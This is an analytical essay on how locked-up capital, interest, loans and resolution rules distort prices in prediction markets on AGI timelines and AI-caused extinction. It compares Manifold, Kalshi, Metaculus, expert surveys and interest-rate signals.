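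### Five million mana in debt

A drawback of loans is that people can borrow more than they can repay. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* describes a Manifold user who noticed that even markets on sure things rarely get close to 100%. The user borrowed heavily from other users and from Manifold, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives.

The user tried to escape the debts by getting the Canadian election market resolved the wrong way, and quickly used the proceeds to repay them. The transfers didn't stand, and the user ended up about 5 million mana in debt. Buying that much mana would have cost about $50,000 at Manifold's price of 100 mana to the dollar.

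Much of this debt was to other users, and Manifold's limits on its own loans don't cover private lending. Even within those limits, users can take a good deal of risk. A user with the top subscription can hold positions worth four times their equity, so a 25% fall in their value would wipe out that equity. According to the FAQ, highly leveraged accounts can go negative when markets resolve. In January one user reported owing around 300% under the old loans, and others had positions they would have had to pay to sell, because the loan exceeded the proceeds.

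Ziddletwix argues that the occasional bankrupt account costs Manifold very little mana compared with paying everyone interest. That is probably true of the mana supply, but the risk to prices is greater, because traders who reach their borrowing limit may have to sell long positions even if they haven't changed their minds. In January, for example, AnonUser began selling positions at a small loss to raise mana.

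### Interest in dollars, and bets in other assets

Real-money exchanges have found interest easier to offer. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post on Economist Writing Every Day, reports that Kalshi pays interest on customers' idle cash as well as their open bets. It also notes that stocks have returned about 7% a year on average. If an exchange paid 4% and a trader could get 7% elsewhere, she would still have a no-trade band about 13 points wide over five years, though stocks carry risks that the interest doesn't.

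According to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, Polymarket also pays interest, though the discount on NO in the 2025 Jesus market suggests it wasn't paying a bond-like rate on that market.

In September 2024, Interactive Brokers paid interest on the current value of a position at half a percentage point below the federal funds rate, the main US overnight interest rate. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* calls this too little and calculates that over ten years a bettor would need an edge of about 20% over traditional investments. Half a point a year compounds to only about 5% over ten years, so the 20% figure implies that those investments earn almost two points a year more than the broker pays. The post also describes long-term markets on Kalshi and Interactive Brokers as thinly traded, citing a Kalshi market resolving in 2030 that had only a few thousand dollars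 in volume and open orders.

Another approach is to have both sides put up bonds or shares in an index fund, all of which go to the winner. The collateral keeps earning a return while they wait, so someone who would have held the same asset anyway gives up no return by betting. With shares, though, the price is harder to read as a probability. If AGI would make share prices rise sharply, a YES contract on AGI that pays in shares pays out when shares are worth most, so its price should be higher than the probability.

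Friends who bet with each other usually put up no collateral. Each keeps the money until one of them has to pay, which the critic compares to a 100% interest-free loan. This removes the opportunity cost, but each side has to trust the other to pay years later.

Chen's idea of short-term markets on a long-term market's price would shorten traders' wait for a payout, but it wouldn't correct the price. If lock-up is holding a market at 20% when informed traders believe the probability is 5%, the best forecast of next month's price is still about 20%.

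PlayMoney, whose developer wrote *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, planned to use reputation points for long-term forecasts so that nobody would have to lock up currency. The site would give more weight to users with more points and play money. This assumes that people who forecast well over weeks also forecast well over years, which the developer calls tentatively true. The developer also concedes that Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, already does mostly the same thing.

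## Reading the prices of AGI and AI-extinction markets

Traders can bet on AGI arriving by several deadlines, but the definition varies by contract. Kalshi's contract, as listed in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet under *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. Manifold has a market for each year. *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* pay if someone creates and publicly announces a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a human can. A much smaller Manifold market, *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*, has four conditions, including expert-level work in at least five fields.

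The last column of the table gives the range of beliefs consistent with each price, calculated with Page and Clemen's formula. A trader whose belief falls in that range would stay out of the market if she could earn 5% a year elsewhere.

| Market | Price | Traders | Time left at that date | Beliefs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, AGI before 2028 | 15% (May 2026) | 305 | 1.6 years | 8% to 16% |
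| Manifold, AGI before 2029 | 29% (April 2026) | 249 | 2.7 years | 19% to 33% |
| Manifold, AGI by 2030 | 50% (May 2026) | 10 | 3.6 years | 40% to 60% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029 | 44% (April 2026) | not listed | 3.7 years | 33% to 53% |

At a price of 29%, the range of beliefs that would keep a trader out extends ten points below the price but only four above it, so if lock-up has changed the price, it has probably raised it. The range is wider for good Manifold traders. One who discounts mana at 0.1% a day would stay out of the 2029 market with any belief from 12% to 36% if she can borrow against her position through uncapped daily loans, and with any belief from 0% to 78% if she can't.

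Kalshi pays interest, which makes up for much of the return traders lose by locking up their money. If the interest is one percentage point a year less than a trader could earn elsewhere, the range of probabilities consistent with the 44% price narrows to 42%–46%. A bigger problem is that the contract depends on OpenAI announcing AGI. OpenAI could do so early for the publicity, or another company could build AGI first.

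The 50% in the small Manifold market deserves almost no weight. Ten people had traded a total of 291 mana, worth about $3, and Manifold markets often open at 50%.

Locked-up capital distorts the prices of shorter contracts less. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 was priced at 15%, which is consistent with traders believing the probability was between 12% and 16%. The Information had earlier reported similar odds, 11% to 15%, on Kalshi and Polymarket for an announcement in the following year.

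Manifold's AGI prices have fallen a long way since early 2025, when AGI before 2028 stood at 47% and AGI before 2029 at 57%. Lock-up distorts prices less as the deadline approaches, but this can't explain much of the fall, because the band for the 2028 market only narrowed from about 13 points to 8, and a price of 47% is too close to 50% for lock-up to have pulled it far. Over the same year, the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, went from mid-2030 to May 2033, a figure recorded in a Manifold market on AI in 2026. So most of the fall seems to have been a real change of opinion.

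### Betting on extinction

In *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Ånestrand (2025) compared two Manifold markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. The market created by the user Martin Randall stood at 5%, while one created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction is highly likely, stood at 13%.

If AI kills everyone, nobody collects on YES. Ånestrand concludes that traders have an incentive to buy NO, which would push the YES price down. But that incentive is weak when the payout is years away. At a YES price of 5%, NO cost 0.95 and would pay 1 in just under five years, a return of about 1% a year. At a YES price of 13%, the return was about 2.9% a year. A bond paying 5% a year returned more in both cases and, like NO, is worth something only if its owner survives.

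This makes the trader's belief about extinction irrelevant to her decision. Suppose she thinks extinction has a 60% chance. NO and the bond are both certain to pay if she survives, and she loses both if she doesn't. So she only needs to compare their returns, as someone who thinks the risk is zero would. She buys NO only if the YES price is above 1 − D, which was about 21% in early 2025. Below that, someone who trades for profit and holds to resolution had no reason to buy either side, so prices of 5% and 13% were compatible with any belief from 0% to 100%.

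For a market closing at the end of 2029, the band was about 29 points wide at the end of 2022, with seven years left, and is about 14 points wide now, with three left. In an extinction market, the band starts at zero for everyone, so its width is also the highest price that profit-minded traders will tolerate. That ceiling will drop to about 9% in one year and 5% in two. A price near the ceiling has to fall as 2030 approaches, even if people become more worried about AI.

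People trading for other reasons determine where the price falls below the ceiling, which is why critics call these markets mana-weighted polls. Prices in related markets can also contradict each other. In comments on a Manifold market about human extinction from any cause before 2030, the user jack noted that its price was lower than that of Randall's market, which covers only extinction by AI. The prices were inconsistent because extinction by AI also counts as extinction from any cause. A trader could have bought YES on extinction from any cause and NO on extinction by AI, and been sure of a profit if humanity survived. But with about seven years to wait, this trade would have beaten a 5% bond only if the two prices differed by more than 29 points.

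Yudkowsky tried to get around the payout problem by setting his market to cancel in 2027 and refund everyone. Until then, gains and losses count toward the wealth that Manifold displays for each trader. YES buyers can therefore gain if the price rises, but nothing ties the price to whether humanity survives, so they are betting on what other traders will think. Ånestrand also suggests that people sympathetic to Yudkowsky's views were more likely to find his market, which could explain some of the difference between 13% and 5%.

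A third market with an early closing date priced extinction at 32%, but only on the condition that someone develops superintelligence by 2030. Anyone who remembers a Manifold price near 30% for extinction may be thinking of this market.

Prices are even less constrained in markets with later deadlines. In early 2025, the markets on AI extinction before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%. Ånestrand took this to mean that forecasters saw little danger after 2060, but the prices could also have been similar because nobody had a reason to correct them. In June 2026, a market on AI extinction before 2100 was at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. At 5% a year, the ceiling for that market is about 97%.

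Markets on smaller catastrophes partly share this problem. Yudkowsky commented on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. YES holders could collect only if AI killed half a billion people and Manifold kept running.

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if he wins. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Econlib, 2017) that the optimist pays first so that the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends. This solves the payout problem, but Caplan still has to wait almost 13 years for his money. Doubling it over that time is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone happy to borrow at that rate would take Yudkowsky's side even if they didn't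 believe AI would end the world.

### Distortions that interest can't remove

A YES contract on AGI pays only if AGI arrives, and AGI might change what money is worth. Suppose a trader thinks a dollar would then be worth only a fraction w as much to her, because goods have become cheap or because she doubts that anyone will honour old property rights. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, she is indifferent between YES and NO at a price of qw/(qw + 1 − q), where q is her belief. If she believes 50% and w is one half, that price is 33%. Paying interest on her stake doesn't correct this, because the interest would also be worth less to her if AGI arrived. A trader with the same 50% belief who expects AGI to take her job may instead want money most if AGI arrives, and she would pay more than 50% for YES.

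The platform might also close before it pays anyone. If this is equally likely whether or not AGI arrives, it acts like a higher discount rate on both YES and NO and widens the band. With three years left, a 5% yearly chance of closure with no payout would widen the band from 14 points to 26. If traders think closure is more likely in a world transformed by AGI, YES loses more value than NO and the price falls.

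Disputes over what counts as AGI can raise or lower the price, depending on the market's rules. In November 2025 a Manifold moderator tied the yearly AGI markets to another market on the year AGI arrives. A yearly market resolves NO if the other market rules out that year and every earlier one. If the other market resolves YES for that year, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty" before deciding. This makes YES harder to get than NO, which should lower the price.

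The creator of the small 2030 market will instead refund everyone if the answer is ambiguous at the deadline. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a clear YES, a 40% chance of a clear NO and a 20% chance of a refund. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the fair price is 50%, ten points above the chance of a clear YES.

### Comparing Manifold with Metaculus and surveys

Metaculus forecasters don't lock up money, so comparing Metaculus and Manifold forecasts on the same question could reveal the effect of lock-up. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a Metaculus question and its criteria, which include assembling a model car and passing a two-hour Turing test (a text conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a human). In April 2026, Manifold's expected date was 2036. A month earlier, the Metaculus date was September 2032, according to a copy of the page saved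 by Longterm Wiki.

Manifold's figure is almost four years later than Metaculus's, partly because it is a mean and Metaculus's is a median. Some forecasters think AGI is many decades away, which makes the mean later than the median. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a median of September 2032 would imply a mean in 2035, about a year before Manifold's figure. Lock-up might explain some of that remaining year, because it pulls a market that runs to 2100 toward the middle of its range. But with 23 traders, the difference could easily be noise.

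Under the same assumption, Metaculus's median of September 2032 implies about a 25% chance of AGI before 2029 and about a 16% chance before 2028. Manifold's yearly markets had 29% and 15%, respectively. We see no sign of a large upward push on the Manifold prices, but the definitions differ enough to hide one. Manifold's yearly markets don't require robotics, which makes them easier to satisfy than the Metaculus question. On the other hand, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, though only seven people had traded on it.

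By early December 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* had moved up to April 15, 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. The median has shifted by more than two years since March, so comparing it with Manifold prices from the spring would be misleading.

Real-money exchanges don't offer a better check. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) found too few shared questions to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus. It found that more heavily traded markets were more accurate among those lasting at least 90 days, but found no clear relationship among shorter ones. The result for longer markets is another reason to distrust AGI markets with ten or twenty traders.

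Metaculus is a less useful comparison for extinction. Its forecasters don't have to lock up money, but those who correctly predict extinction won't be alive to benefit from their scores. Its forecasts also conflict with each other. In the comments on the Manifold extinction market, jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts and got a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI this decade, or more if the steps are correlated. At the time, Metaculus's forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.4%. Forecasters could have corrected this without locking up money, so lock-up can't be the only reason that extinction forecasts are incoherent.

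Some people who trust these markets argue that Manifold, Metaculus and expert surveys all give AI extinction a chance of roughly 5% to 10%, so none of them can be far off. Critics reply that similar people who have read the same arguments may be answering in all three places. I think the critics have the better case, especially for Manifold. If an extinction market works as a poll, it should agree with other polls whether or not they are right.

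Sources disagree on when AGI will arrive. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and skilled forecasters in April and May 2026 and got a median of 2050. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. This demanding definition probably explains some of the 18-year gap with Metaculus.

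Forecasters can also all err in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that skilled forecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress. If Manifold's traders shared that error, their AGI prices could be too low even though locked-up capital raises the prices of long shots.

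### The Olympiad market

In early 2022, a trader pushed Manifold's market on whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, a question that now has an answer, from 58% to 40%. The wait was almost four years and a 5% annual return was available elsewhere, so holding NO bought at 40% made sense only for someone who put the probability below about 27%.

The trader's side was wrong. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think met the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

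We can learn very little about lock-up from this. Both prices were close to 50%, where lock-up distorts prices least. And an event that happens is only 1.45 times as likely under a 58% forecast as under a 40% one, so the result is only weak evidence for the higher price. To tell whether events priced at 20% happen 14% of the time, we would need about 130 independent markets. AGI markets for different years are far from independent, since one breakthrough could settle many of them.

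### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose using long-term interest rates instead. People have less reason to save now if they expect AGI to make them much richer or to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract money, so interest rates after inflation should rise. Long-term rates were low in early 2023, and the three concluded that investors weren't expecting either outcome within the next few decades.

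In the standard model behind this argument, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus a growth term, which is expected consumption growth multiplied by a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If that number is 1, ten extra percentage points of expected yearly growth raise the interest rate ten points. A yearly extinction risk of 5% raises it about five points by making people more impatient.

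Bonds avoid some of the problems with prediction markets. They pay interest while you wait, and the market is so large that no group of enthusiasts can easily set the price. But an investor who expects AGI and bets on higher rates can profit early only if other investors come around to her view. If they don't, her payoff may come only once AGI has arrived, when money could be worth much less or nobody may enforce the contract. Low rates could therefore mean that investors don't expect AGI, or that those who do can't profit much from betting on it. Rates also depend on government borrowing, ageing populations and other things unrelated to AI.

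If traders came to expect AGI soon and interest rates rose as a result, the no-trade band would widen, making AGI prices harder to interpret at a time when more people wanted to understand them. With three years left, the band is about 14 points wide if money earns 5% a year elsewhere, and about 25 points wide if it earns 10%.
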